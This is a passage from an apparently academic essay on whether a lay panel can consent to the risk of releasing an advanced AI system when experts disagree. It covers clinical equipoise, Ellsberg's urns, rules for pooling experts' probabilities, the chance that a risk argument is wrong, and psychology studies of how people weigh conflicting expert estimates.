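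In medicine, disagreement this wide would be a reason to do more research before putting volunteers at risk. London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, classify expert opinion by how widely it spreads, whether it forms rival camps and whether a minority holds extreme views. When opinion is spread over the whole range, they suspect that the science is immature and suggest laboratory work or small early studies before a large trial. When experts have formed camps, they advise researchers to directly address patients' doubts about the experts' competence. Expert opinion on AI fits both descriptions, since the survey estimates are widely spread and Field's respondents fell into two clusters with different theories of how advanced systems will behave.

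**A trial cannot settle the matter safely.** Freedman's clinical equipoise justifies a trial only if it can be expected to resolve the dispute, and releasing the system cannot be expected to do that. Suppose a panel member trusts the sceptic and the worried expert equally, and the company releases the system without any catastrophe. The sceptic had given this result a 99.9% chance and the worried expert 80%, so by Bayes' rule her confidence in the sceptic should rise only from 50% to about 56%. A catastrophe would settle the argument, but there might be nobody left to learn from it. A medical trial can stop early when too many volunteers are harmed, and the remaining volunteers and all future patients can still benefit.

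Safer studies, such as tests of how a confined AI system behaves, resemble the early research that London and colleagues recommend. They could change some minds without endangering the public, although strong evidence does not always persuade experts who have their own theory. In 1970, a well-run trial found that the diabetes drug tolbutamide was ineffective and possibly harmful, but many doctors continued to believe in it. Worried AI researchers could likewise dismiss a system's good behaviour as a result of confinement, and sceptics could dismiss misbehaviour as a result of an artificial test.

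A bystander cannot decline the risk of a new AI system the way a patient can decline to join a trial. Parents who did not want their baby in the SUPPORT trial could refuse, and the baby's own doctors would then choose the oxygen level. Evans and London also defend a patient's freedom to join a trial, arguing that nobody should deny him a treatment that a reasonable minority of experts would recommend. Their argument works because the patient takes the risk himself. A person who accepts the risk of a new AI system also accepts it for her neighbours, including those who agree with the worried experts.

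London and colleagues advise researchers to explain to patients how expert opinion is skewed, so that patients can choose a trial that suits their tolerance for risk. A cautious patient can then take the standard treatment and leave the risk to others, but nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction. The philosopher Don Marquis proposed conscripting patients to solve medicine's recruitment problem, and thought that nothing less could justify the trials doctors were already running. Freedman answered that conscription might let researchers continue those trials but would hardly justify them, and that a patient who had heard about the experts' disagreement had every right to refuse.

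## Whether a person can consent to a risk of unknown probability

Premise 3 is correct that someone who knows only that experts put a risk somewhere between 0.1% and 30% does not know how probable it is. But patients and trial volunteers often give informed consent without knowing the odds, so something else they know must make their consent informed. Whether a person facing a possible AI catastrophe can know as much as they do depends partly on the kind of uncertainty she faces.

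### Four kinds of uncertainty

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. An insurer who covers ten thousand houses against fire faces risk in Knight's sense, because past fires show roughly how many will burn. The founder of a company selling a new kind of product faces uncertainty.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg sharpened the distinction in 1961 with two urns. One contains fifty red balls and fifty black ones. The other contains a hundred red and black balls in a proportion the players don't know. A player wins a prize by naming a colour and then drawing it. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn. No estimate of the chance of drawing red can explain this. If they avoid betting on red in the second urn because they think its chance is below 50%, they must think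 the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. They avoid the second urn because they don't know its mix.

The chance of drawing a red ball from Ellsberg's first urn is known. His second urn involves ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probability itself. The ambiguity is mild, since everyone agrees that the urn holds a hundred balls, each red or black, and that the draw is fair.

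Suppose three people have looked into a third urn, which holds a thousand balls. One reports a single black ball, another thirty and another three hundred, and they also disagree about whether the black balls are near the top. This is deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes. A fourth urn might contain anything, even a scorpion, so nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities.

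The dispute over AI mostly resembles the urn with three witnesses. Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk fits Ellsberg's second urn better, and Yampolskiy thinks AI is like the urn that might contain anything.

### Three experts and a 5% limit

Suppose a lay panel will approve an AI system only if the chance of catastrophe is at most 5%. Three experts estimate that chance at 0.1%, 3% and 30%. All three estimates are for the same event by the same date, assuming the panel approves. A 5% limit is very lax, since a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, but it keeps the example simple.

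The panel needs a pooled estimate to compare the experts' views with its limit. A pooled estimate is one probability computed from several experts' probabilities by a stated rule. Some rules use odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. In the table, p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three experts' probabilities, and o₁, o₂ and o₃ are the corresponding odds.

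| Rule | Formula | Result | Decision at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3 | 11.0% | Refuse |
| Median | The middle estimate | 3% | Approve |
| Geometric mean | ∛(p₁ × p₂ × p₃) | 2.1% | Approve |
| Geometric mean of odds | o = ∛(o₁ × o₂ × o₃), then o / (1 + o) | 2.3% | Approve |
| Worst case | The highest estimate | 30% | Refuse |

**Arithmetic mean.** This rule is right if one expert has a sound estimate, the other two add nothing, and the panel can't tell which expert is which. Each figure then has a one-in-three chance of being the sound one, so the total risk is a third of 0.1% plus a third of 3% plus a third of 30%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, makes this case and adds that probabilities are the right scale for decisions. Expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability of catastrophe, so averaging the experts' probabilities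 gives the same expected deaths as calculating expected deaths for each expert and averaging the results.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend the arithmetic mean as a fair procedure. They describe a theorem that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, only averages with fixed weights meet two requirements. The pooled view must match the experts' view when they all agree, and the pooled probability of an event must depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Under such a rule, whoever sets the panel's agenda also cannot change the pooled probability of extinction by adding a question about unemployment.

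The geometric mean of odds does not give this protection. In an example from the online essay, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The pooled probability of each event is 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Scaling the total up to 100% raises each event to 33.3%, so the pooled probability of an event depends on whether someone also asked about the other two.

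Dietrich and List nevertheless deny that the arithmetic mean is the best way to track the truth, because its result can depend on whether experts update on new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose the three experts learn something that they all agree is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If each expert revises his estimate and the panel then averages them, it gets 17.4%. If the panel instead revises its old average of 11.0%, it gets 19.9%. The geometric mean of odds gives 4.5% in either order.

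A reader of the online essay raised another objection, using an example in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in a hundred million and a badly confused tenth person puts it at one in ten. Their average is about one in a hundred, which makes a ticket seem worth buying.

The plain geometric mean gives catastrophe a probability of 2.1% and no catastrophe 87.9%, which add up to about 90% instead of 100%. Rescaling the two figures to add up to 100% gives 2.3% for catastrophe, the same as the geometric mean of odds.

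Both geometric rules give very low estimates much more influence than the arithmetic mean does. If the first expert lowered his estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would still be 11.0%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to about 0.24%. Such a drop is sensible if he has strong evidence, but dangerous if he is careless. An estimate of exactly zero would bring the pooled figure to zero regardless of the other estimates. The third expert would have to raise his estimate from 30% to about 82% before the panel would refuse under the geometric mean of odds.

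In 2014 the statistician Ville Satopää and his colleagues tested rules for pooling about 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. That is good evidence for how to pool forecasts of elections and treaties, but nobody can score forecasts of extinction in this way. A panel may also consider it much worse to believe 2% when the truth is 30% than the reverse, and the usual accuracy scores penalise both mistakes equally.

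Dietrich and List consider another rule, which multiplies the evidence of experts who each have private information. Suppose everyone started at 1% and each expert then found independent evidence. The first expert's evidence would count about ten to one against catastrophe, the second's three to one in favour and the third's more than forty to one in favour. Together they would raise the probability from 1% to 11.5%. If everyone had started at 50%, all three estimates would be evidence against catastrophe, and the combined probability would be about one in 75,000. AI researchers mostly read the same papers, so this rule would probably count the same evidence several times.

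Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, find that no single pooling strategy suits every occasion. They also discuss leaving the disagreement as an interval, here 0.1% to 30%. This is the most honest summary of what the experts think, but the interval contains the panel's limit, so the members still need some way to decide. The cautious choice is to use the worst case, the top of the interval. One argument for this is that a panel can usually reconsider a refusal but may never get the chance to reconsider a wrong approval.

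The worst-case rule depends heavily on the choice of witnesses. If the organisers added Yampolskiy, the figure would become 99%, and a hundred more experts who said 0.1% would not lower it. Refusing the system may also carry a risk of catastrophe, as the previous section's comparison of two AI options showed, and some expert may estimate that risk to be alarmingly high too.

Panel members might never learn that someone chose a rule for combining the experts' estimates. A briefing paper could honestly report the combined estimate as 2.3% or as 11%, depending on the rule. By the reasonable-patient standard, the rule is material, because any reasonable member would want to know that another respectable method reverses the decision. The weights are material too, because even the arithmetic mean would fall below 5% if the organisers gave the third expert less than about 12% of the weight and split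 the rest equally between the other two.

The choice of rule doesn't always change the decision. Every rule in the table leads to refusal at Aaronson's limit of 2%, and all of them would lead to approval at a limit of 40%. A panel that sees the results of several rules can tell whether its decision depends on which one it uses.

### When the argument behind an estimate may be wrong

Pooling rules take each expert's figure at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this is a mistake when the figure is very small. A scientist who calculates the probability of a disaster really gives its probability on the assumption that her argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

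P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, arguments of this quality are wrong one time in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe is 1% if this argument is wrong. The possibility of a mistake then adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, to the risk. This makes the real risk about ten thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. In their own example, Ord and colleagues suppose that the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong is only one in a thousand, which still makes the risk about a thousand times the report's figure.

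An error rate of one in a thousand is a modest assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. In hospitals, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error, even though such errors can kill.

"Probing the Improbable" (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) sorts mistakes into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a mistaken theory, because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactive decay. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model. They expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen.

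Ord and colleagues agree that correcting a flaw could just as easily lower a middling risk estimate as raise it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any correction will raise it. The correction hardly matters at higher risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. They also argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two tiny risks cancel. This argument doesn't apply to an activity that has a plausible way of causing disaster.

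Independent arguments make a safety claim more reliable. Physicists defending the Large Hadron Collider argued first that any black holes it made would evaporate. If they did not, cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, would have been making similar black holes all along without destroying the Earth. The collider's black holes could then be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not do. Even if they could, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars. Someone worried about the collider has to suppose that all three arguments fail. Even so, Ord and colleagues thought the safety report should not settle the question.

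Lawyers have the same problem when they assess an expert's estimate of a tiny probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in Oxford in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>. The chance that somebody has made a mistake is far larger, so the number is little help to a judge deciding how safe the experiment is.

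The panel can apply the formula to the first expert's estimate of 0.1%. Suppose this estimate rests on a single argument, that people will always be able to switch the system off, and that the panel would believe the 30% estimate if the argument were wrong. If the panel thinks there is more than about a one-in-six chance that the argument is wrong, its overall estimate passes 5%. The same doubt about the third expert's 30%, with 0.1% as the alternative, would lower that estimate only to about 25%.

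The correction is justified only if the first expert has not already made it. A forecaster who settles on 0.1% after considering all the arguments, including the chance that he has misunderstood them, has already allowed for mistakes. Correcting his figure again would count the same doubt twice. The panel therefore needs to ask each expert whether his number comes straight from an argument or already allows for the argument's possible faults.

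### Who decides what is safe enough

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) criticised how physicists had reassured the public about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in the United States. Some people feared it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One group of physicists reasoned from the number of exploding stars that the chance of this over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, and called this bound "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

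A second group had said that a bound of roughly one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the group removed the remark and declined to say what risk was acceptable. Kent believed that the government had based its authorisation of the collider partly on the original paper, and he knew of no attempt to seek permission again.

The physicists had calculated upper bounds, so the true risk could be anywhere from zero to the bound. Kent did not claim that the collider was dangerous, but he thought that anyone who relied on a bound alone should ask whether she would go ahead if the true risk were equal to it. This resembles the worst-case rule, except that the physicists' figure was meant as an upper limit on the risk. The panel's third expert gave 30% as his best estimate, so the true risk could be higher.

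He also compared the collider with British rules for nuclear waste, which capped the annual risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people at one in a million. Scaled up to everyone on Earth, the same standard would allow a risk of about 10<sup>-15</sup> per year, and less if future generations count. Most published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are more than ten orders of magnitude higher.

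Physicists objected that Kent ignored the benefits of research. He granted that benefits could justify a risk, but said that the collider's defenders had made a different claim, that the risk was negligible. Some physicists preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent answered that a risk people cannot avoid does not justify imposing an avoidable one on third parties. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year who had not agreed to the danger could hardly defend itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

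Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. The panel followed the first part of this advice by setting its 5% limit in advance. But unless it also chooses its pooling rule in advance, whoever combines the estimates will know which rule produces which verdict.

### Whether it is enough to admit that nobody knows

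People knowingly take risks that nobody can quantify when they emigrate, marry or start businesses, and few of us would say that they have not really agreed to those risks. On this view, a person gives informed consent if she understands the state of the evidence, including its gaps. Premise 1 is then mistaken, because she does not need to know the probability itself.

A defender of this view can also question whether there is any probability for her to learn. Someone could count the balls in Ellsberg's second urn, but there is nothing comparable to count for an AI catastrophe, and its probability may be only a measure of how strongly a well-informed person should expect it. If so, someone who has heard the estimates and the reasons for them is not missing a fact that anyone else has. Premise 3 treats the range of estimates as a poor substitute for the true figure, but according to premise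 2 no credible single figure exists.

A person who doesn't know the probability of a catastrophe can't compare the risk with the most she would accept, whoever is to blame for that. How serious this is depends on what she stands to lose, who else knows more about the risk, and whether she can later withdraw her consent.

A player stakes £10 on drawing red from Ellsberg's second urn. She understands the game and knows that nobody will tell her the proportion of red to black balls. Her consent seems valid, partly because the organiser doesn't know the proportion either. It would be doubtful if he had counted the balls and kept quiet. If she may choose her colour, she can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide between red and black, which gives her a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. A panel considering AI risk can't remove the ambiguity this way, because nobody can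 choose which outcome will count as a catastrophe.

In March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that its makers hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Within hours, the men's immune systems were attacking their own organs, and all six needed intensive care. They survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

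Nobody could have told these men how likely their reactions were. British regulators later concluded that the most likely cause was an unpredicted biological effect in humans. Critics focused on the trial's design, and few people concluded that consent to a first trial is impossible. The investigators had dosed the men about ten minutes apart, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others. A government expert group recommended that researchers leave time between volunteers and choose starting doses more cautiously. A volunteer may accept that nobody knows what a drug will do and still fairly assume that researchers have taken obvious steps to detect harm before exposing more people than necessary.

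A healthy volunteer who doesn't know how risky a new drug is still knows a good deal about drugs in general. Researchers have tested thousands of them on healthy people, and major disasters are very rare. No comparable record exists for superhuman AI systems.

Biobanks store blood and tissue for studies that nobody has yet planned. UK Biobank recruited half a million people between 2006 and 2010 and asked them to agree to health research in general. The American Common Rule now allows this kind of broad consent for identifiable samples, provided that researchers describe the types of study they might do and warn people that they may not hear about particular ones. Donors agree without knowing the probability of harm or exactly what might cause it.

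The case of the Havasupai, a tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, showed the limits of such consent. In the 1990s, many of them gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University for what they thought was work on diabetes, although their consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration. The migration research conflicted with the Havasupai's own account of their origins. The university settled the dispute for $700,000 in 2010. A general description can cover uses that donors would expect, but it is a weak basis for uses they would have refused if asked. Biobank donors can also usually withdraw their samples, but nobody could withdraw from the effects of a released AI system.

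A passenger asks two equally experienced pilots about the same flight. One puts the chance of a crash at 0.1% and the other at 30%. If she boards after hearing both, she does so knowing, unlike the urn player, that a competent person thinks she is making a terrible mistake. She can also ask the pilots for their reasons. If the second has seen ice on the wings and the first hasn't looked, she should believe the second. If both have seen the ice and disagree about how much it matters, she will have to decide whom to believe.

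Most passengers would not need a rule for pooling the two pilots' estimates. The arithmetic mean is about 15% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 2%, and hardly anyone would take a holiday flight at either risk. But suppose a passenger is a refugee who would accept a 5% risk to escape a war. She would refuse to fly if she used the arithmetic mean and agree if she used the geometric mean. She can still consent, because she is risking her own life and the other passengers are free not to fly, so it is up to her how much weight to give the pilot with the higher estimate.

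A panel member can understand the disagreement as well as this passenger does, but she can't leave everyone else free to weigh the pilots differently. The panel has to agree on one way of dealing with the disagreement and apply it to people who would have chosen another. Admitting ignorance is therefore a better answer to the argument when one person is deciding about their own risk than when a panel is deciding.

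### When nobody knows what could happen

The passenger and the urn player at least know what they might lose, but Yampolskiy doubts that people facing advanced AI know even that. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict what a smarter-than-human system will do to achieve its objectives, even if we know those objectives. He reasons that if a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the definition of the system as more intelligent than any person.

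The proof shows at most that no one can work out every decision of a more intelligent system by thinking about it. A weaker player can often predict a stronger one when the right move is obvious, and someone with a copy of a program can sometimes predict its behaviour by running the copy.

It also concerns the system's actions rather than their results. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but they could predict that it would try to win. A person playing against it might be fairly sure of losing without knowing how. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions about AI can be better than chance, and he quotes others who think we could predict a good deal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that we could predict roughly what world a superintelligent system would produce if we knew its values, and the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that the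 laws of physics exclude some outcomes. Yampolskiy himself expects instrumental convergence, which would make some of a system's intermediate goals predictable.

Consent usually depends more on knowing the results than the steps, and the disclosure cases never required a patient to know every cut. But her surgeon shares her understanding of what would count as harm, and an AI system may not. Yampolskiy worries that almost any goal can be reached in countless ways, most of which have unacceptable side effects. People who know that a system's goal is to cure cancer may have no idea what else it will do on the way. Like the Havasupai, they would have been told the general purpose but not warned of the use that would matter to them.

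One reply is that a person can consent to unknown harms if she knows a limit on how bad they can be and would accept the worst outcome even if it were certain. Neither the probability of that outcome nor the exact way it comes about then matters to her consent. The urn player, for example, can ignore the proportion of red balls because she can lose at most £10 and would not mind much if she lost it for certain.

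Extinction does not work as a limit of this kind, because almost nobody would accept it as a certainty. People who are willing to risk it, as Aaronson is if the probability is below 2%, are willing because they think it is unlikely enough. Knowing that extinction is the worst case means they don't have to list every way AI might kill everyone, but they still need to know how likely extinction is. The TGN1412 volunteers were in a similar position, since they would not have agreed to certain organ failure and relied on the good record of earlier trials.

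A person could accept her own certain death, perhaps because she is very old and ill, but her acceptance would cover only her own loss. Extinction would also kill people who have not consented and prevent all future generations from existing. Kent crudely estimated that the Earth could support 10<sup>17</sup> more human lives before it becomes uninhabitable.

Yampolskiy denies that extinction is the worst possible outcome. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), later published in a journal as *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he warns that any worst-case scenario may leave out dangers nobody has thought of. He mentions suffering risks, in which AI causes suffering on an enormous scale, and systems deliberately designed to be malevolent. Someone who thinks these would be worse than extinction cannot treat extinction as the upper limit of the harm she is accepting.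 These dangers are also hard to fit into the survey estimates, most of which cover only extinction or loss of control.

If people refused every option that carried any chance of extinction, they could not choose anything. Even rejecting an AI system might leave humanity more exposed to a pandemic that the system would have helped to stop. A panel therefore has to compare probabilities as well as worst outcomes, and experts disagree about the probabilities.

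As with the survey estimates, someone whose limit is below all three experts' estimates, here below 0.1%, can refuse without choosing a pooling rule, unless she has good reason to think that all three overestimate the risk. A member with a 5% limit who approves is as informed as she is only if that member has seen that the arithmetic mean of the estimates is above 5%.

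## How people respond to conflicting expert estimates

According to premise 4, a lay panel cannot judge between the experts and will adopt the framing it hears most. If so, the same is probably true of people who hear the experts on their own, whom psychologists and economists have tested far more often than panels. Few of their experiments concern AI. Most concern medical treatments, insurance or official statistics, and involve much narrower disagreements than the one about catastrophe.

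### What people understand after disclosure

*Participants' Understanding of Informed Consent in Clinical Trials over Three Decades* (Nguyen Thanh Tam et al., 2015) combined 103 studies that tested trial volunteers on what they had agreed to. About 76% understood that they could leave at any time, and 67% understood the risks and side effects. Only 55% could name at least one risk, and 52% understood randomisation.

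Volunteers do worse when they have to understand uncertainty. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* (Maksimova, van Thiel and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of experimental cancer treatments in which around 80% of patients did not understand that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part added risks. It also cites evidence that many people think approval by the US Food and Drug Administration guarantees that a drug works or has no severe side effects. Doctors often overestimate the evidence behind an approval too, so they are poorly placed to correct their patients.

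Maksimova and colleagues distinguish misunderstanding from unrealistic optimism. A cancer patient may know that a drug rarely works and still expect it to work for them. There is less room for this mistake with extinction, because everyone would die, though a panel member could be too hopeful about humanity as a whole.

These figures measure how well ordinary consent procedures work, and people with more time and a neutral guide might do better. Half to three-quarters of volunteers understood most of what Tam and colleagues examined, so laypeople can understand a risk. But the 80% failure rate in the cancer trials is more relevant to the panel, since its members would also have to understand that nobody knows how things will turn out.

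### A shared range and a conflict

Two experts can share the same uncertainty, both saying that a risk lies between 0.5% and 2%, or they can disagree, one saying 0.5% and the other 2%. In *Conflict aversion* (1999), the psychologist Michael Smithson reported three studies in which people generally preferred two sources who agreed on something vague to two who contradicted each other, and found the conflicting sources less credible. When the outcome was bad, however, their preferences were almost evenly split. This exception matters for AI risk because extinction is an extremely bad outcome.

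Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested 80 insurance professionals in the United States, nearly two-thirds of them actuaries. Each imagined insuring 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with a claim of $100,000 for every badly damaged home. Two risk-modelling firms estimated the probability of damage. In some versions both estimated 1%, in others both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and in the rest one estimated 0.5% and the other 2%.

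Compared with the agreed 1%, the average one-year premium was 25% higher when the firms shared a range and 30% higher when they disagreed. The difference between 25% and 30% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). For floods and hurricanes, the professionals charged slightly more when the firms disagreed than when they shared a range, but for house fires they charged 8% less. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007), an earlier survey of 78 French actuaries, also found higher premiums when the probability was ambiguous.

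The American result may partly reflect how people average. The 1% figure is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, but their arithmetic mean is 1.25%. An insurer who used the arithmetic mean would expect to lose $1,250 per house instead of $1,000, and could charge 25% more without disliking uncertainty. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they put the expected loss at $1,125, which is too low. Still, median premiums rose by at least 50%, which averaging alone would not explain.

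For house fires, 58% of the professionals agreed that both firms had done their work very well when the firms gave the same figure, but only 20% did when the figures conflicted. For hurricanes, conflict made no significant difference to their ratings of the firms. Insurers have long records of house fires and expect competent experts to agree about them, but they know hurricanes are hard to model. People who think AI risk is similarly hard to model may therefore forgive experts for disagreeing, while people who expect a scientific answer may conclude that the experts are incompetent.

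*An Experimental Investigation of Treatment Decisions under Ambiguity and Conflict* (Shou, Gulliver and colleagues, 2025) describes a May 2020 study in which 805 Australians chose between two imaginary treatments for COVID-19. Participants read that two medical experiments had both found that the first would cure 50% of patients. For the second, some read that both experiments gave a range of 35–65%, and others that one gave 35% and the other 65%. Most people preferred the treatment with the precise figure, and the preference was stronger when the experiments gave conflicting figures for the other treatment. Conflict also reduced their trust in the sources. The effects were small. A statistical model that included the type of uncertainty, the wording and personal characteristics such as age and anxiety explained very little of the variation in preferences.

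Half the participants read what share of patients would "be cured" and the other half read what share would "remain ill". The precise figure was 50% and the others were symmetrical around it, so the two versions described identical treatments. People who read the "remain ill" version trusted the sources less, and the wording affected trust more than whether the estimates were presented as a range or a conflict. This is a small example of how framing changes people's judgment when the facts stay the same, as premise 4 predicts.

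People may not distinguish conflicting estimates from a range unless they see both. In *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023) describe an experiment in which people chose between a certain $5 and a gamble worth up to $120. The gamble's odds were a known 50%, a range such as 25–75%, or two conflicting figures such as 25% and 75%. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that, in choices like these, people treated a conflict exactly as they treated a range when comparing a gamble with a small certain sum, but overwhelmingly avoided the conflict when choosing between it and an equivalent range. A panel told only that one expert says 0.1% and another 30% might therefore react as it would to a range of 0.1–30%.

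### Which expert gets more weight

Viscusi and colleagues (1991) asked 646 adults in Greensboro, North Carolina, to imagine moving to an area where two studies disagreed about the risk of nerve disease or lymph cancer. Participants did not simply average the two estimates, as might be expected of someone who trusted both studies equally and had no other information. In later research on environmental risks, *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1999) found that people gave too much weight to the higher estimate, especially when experts disagreed. Viscusi (1997) had already found this, whether the higher estimate came from government or industry.

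Leaning towards the higher estimate can be a sensible way to act when underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it, but it is a poor way to form a belief. Someone who overestimates the risk out of caution and then also sets a strict limit on it has counted the same caution twice. A panel whose experts put the risk at 0.1% and 30% would lean towards refusal even if it heard from the sceptic more often, so on this evidence panels respond to more than how often each side speaks.

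The expert's confidence matters too. Baillon and colleagues (2012) found that people gave extra weight to advisers who expressed certainty. In the AI debate, this would favour people at the extremes, such as Yampolskiy and LeCun, over Hinton, who admits that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. It would also give experts who hide their doubts more influence than those who admit them.

Not everyone leans towards the alarming estimate. When experts disagreed, the smokers in Viscusi, Magat and Huber's study gave the higher figure less weight than non-smokers did. They may have become used to discounting warnings, or people who discount warnings may be more likely to smoke. Either way, people with the same information reached different conclusions. People who already rely on AI at work may similarly discount the worried experts.

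### What a stated range does to trust

Experts sometimes avoid mentioning uncertainty because they fear losing people's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some participants read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read either that the figure could be between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000 or that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

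The table combines the four online experiments. The effects are in standard deviations, so 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| What readers judged | Effect of a numerical range | Effect of a statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number was | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

People noticed the range and trusted the number slightly less, which is reasonable, but they trusted the source almost as much as before. A vague verbal statement reduced trust more. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Those who saw that the rate of 3.9% could be between 3.7% and 4.1% thought the figure more uncertain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians no less.

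AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that it is fine to express uncertainty numerically when talking to the public. That is a fair summary of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, but in those experiments one source described the limits of its own figure, whereas AI Impacts' own surveys of researchers show a conflict between many sources. The experiments also concerned facts about the present, such as unemployment and migration, that someone could in principle check. In one experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. If readers are that insensitive to width, a panel that hears "0.1% to 30%" may not appreciate how little that range rules out.

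Hiding uncertainty can backfire when people later hear conflicting information. In an online trial, participants read a government announcement about COVID-19 vaccines that was either certain or open about what was unknown, then received information that conflicted with it. Those who read the certain version lost more trust and became less willing to have the vaccine, by about a third of a standard deviation in each case. A company that assures a panel its AI system is safe could expect a similar reaction when an expert testifies that it may not be.

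### Hearing a claim again

Repetition makes a claim seem more likely to be true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), students rated sixty plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of the twenty statements that appeared every time rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new statements barely changed. *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies and found an effect of 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

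Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that repetition made people more inclined to believe statements that contradicted what they knew, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, found that people could resist this effect if they judged each statement's accuracy when they first read it, but only if they knew enough to spot the error. Most members of a panel on AI would not know enough to do so.

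This evidence supports premise 4 only up to a point. In *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated some statements up to 27 times. The second hearing increased belief the most, and each later one added less. If a panel heard the sceptic three times and the worried expert nine times, repetition would therefore have had most of its effect for both. The experiments also mostly used trivia that nobody disputed in front of the participants, so they cannot show whether a repeated claim keeps its advantage when another expert has just attacked it.

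### Who looks like an expert

People also decide who counts as an expert. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) asked a large, representative sample of American adults to judge fictional scientists with impressive academic careers. Each scientist took a position on climate change, nuclear waste disposal or concealed-carry laws. The researchers varied the position but kept the career the same.

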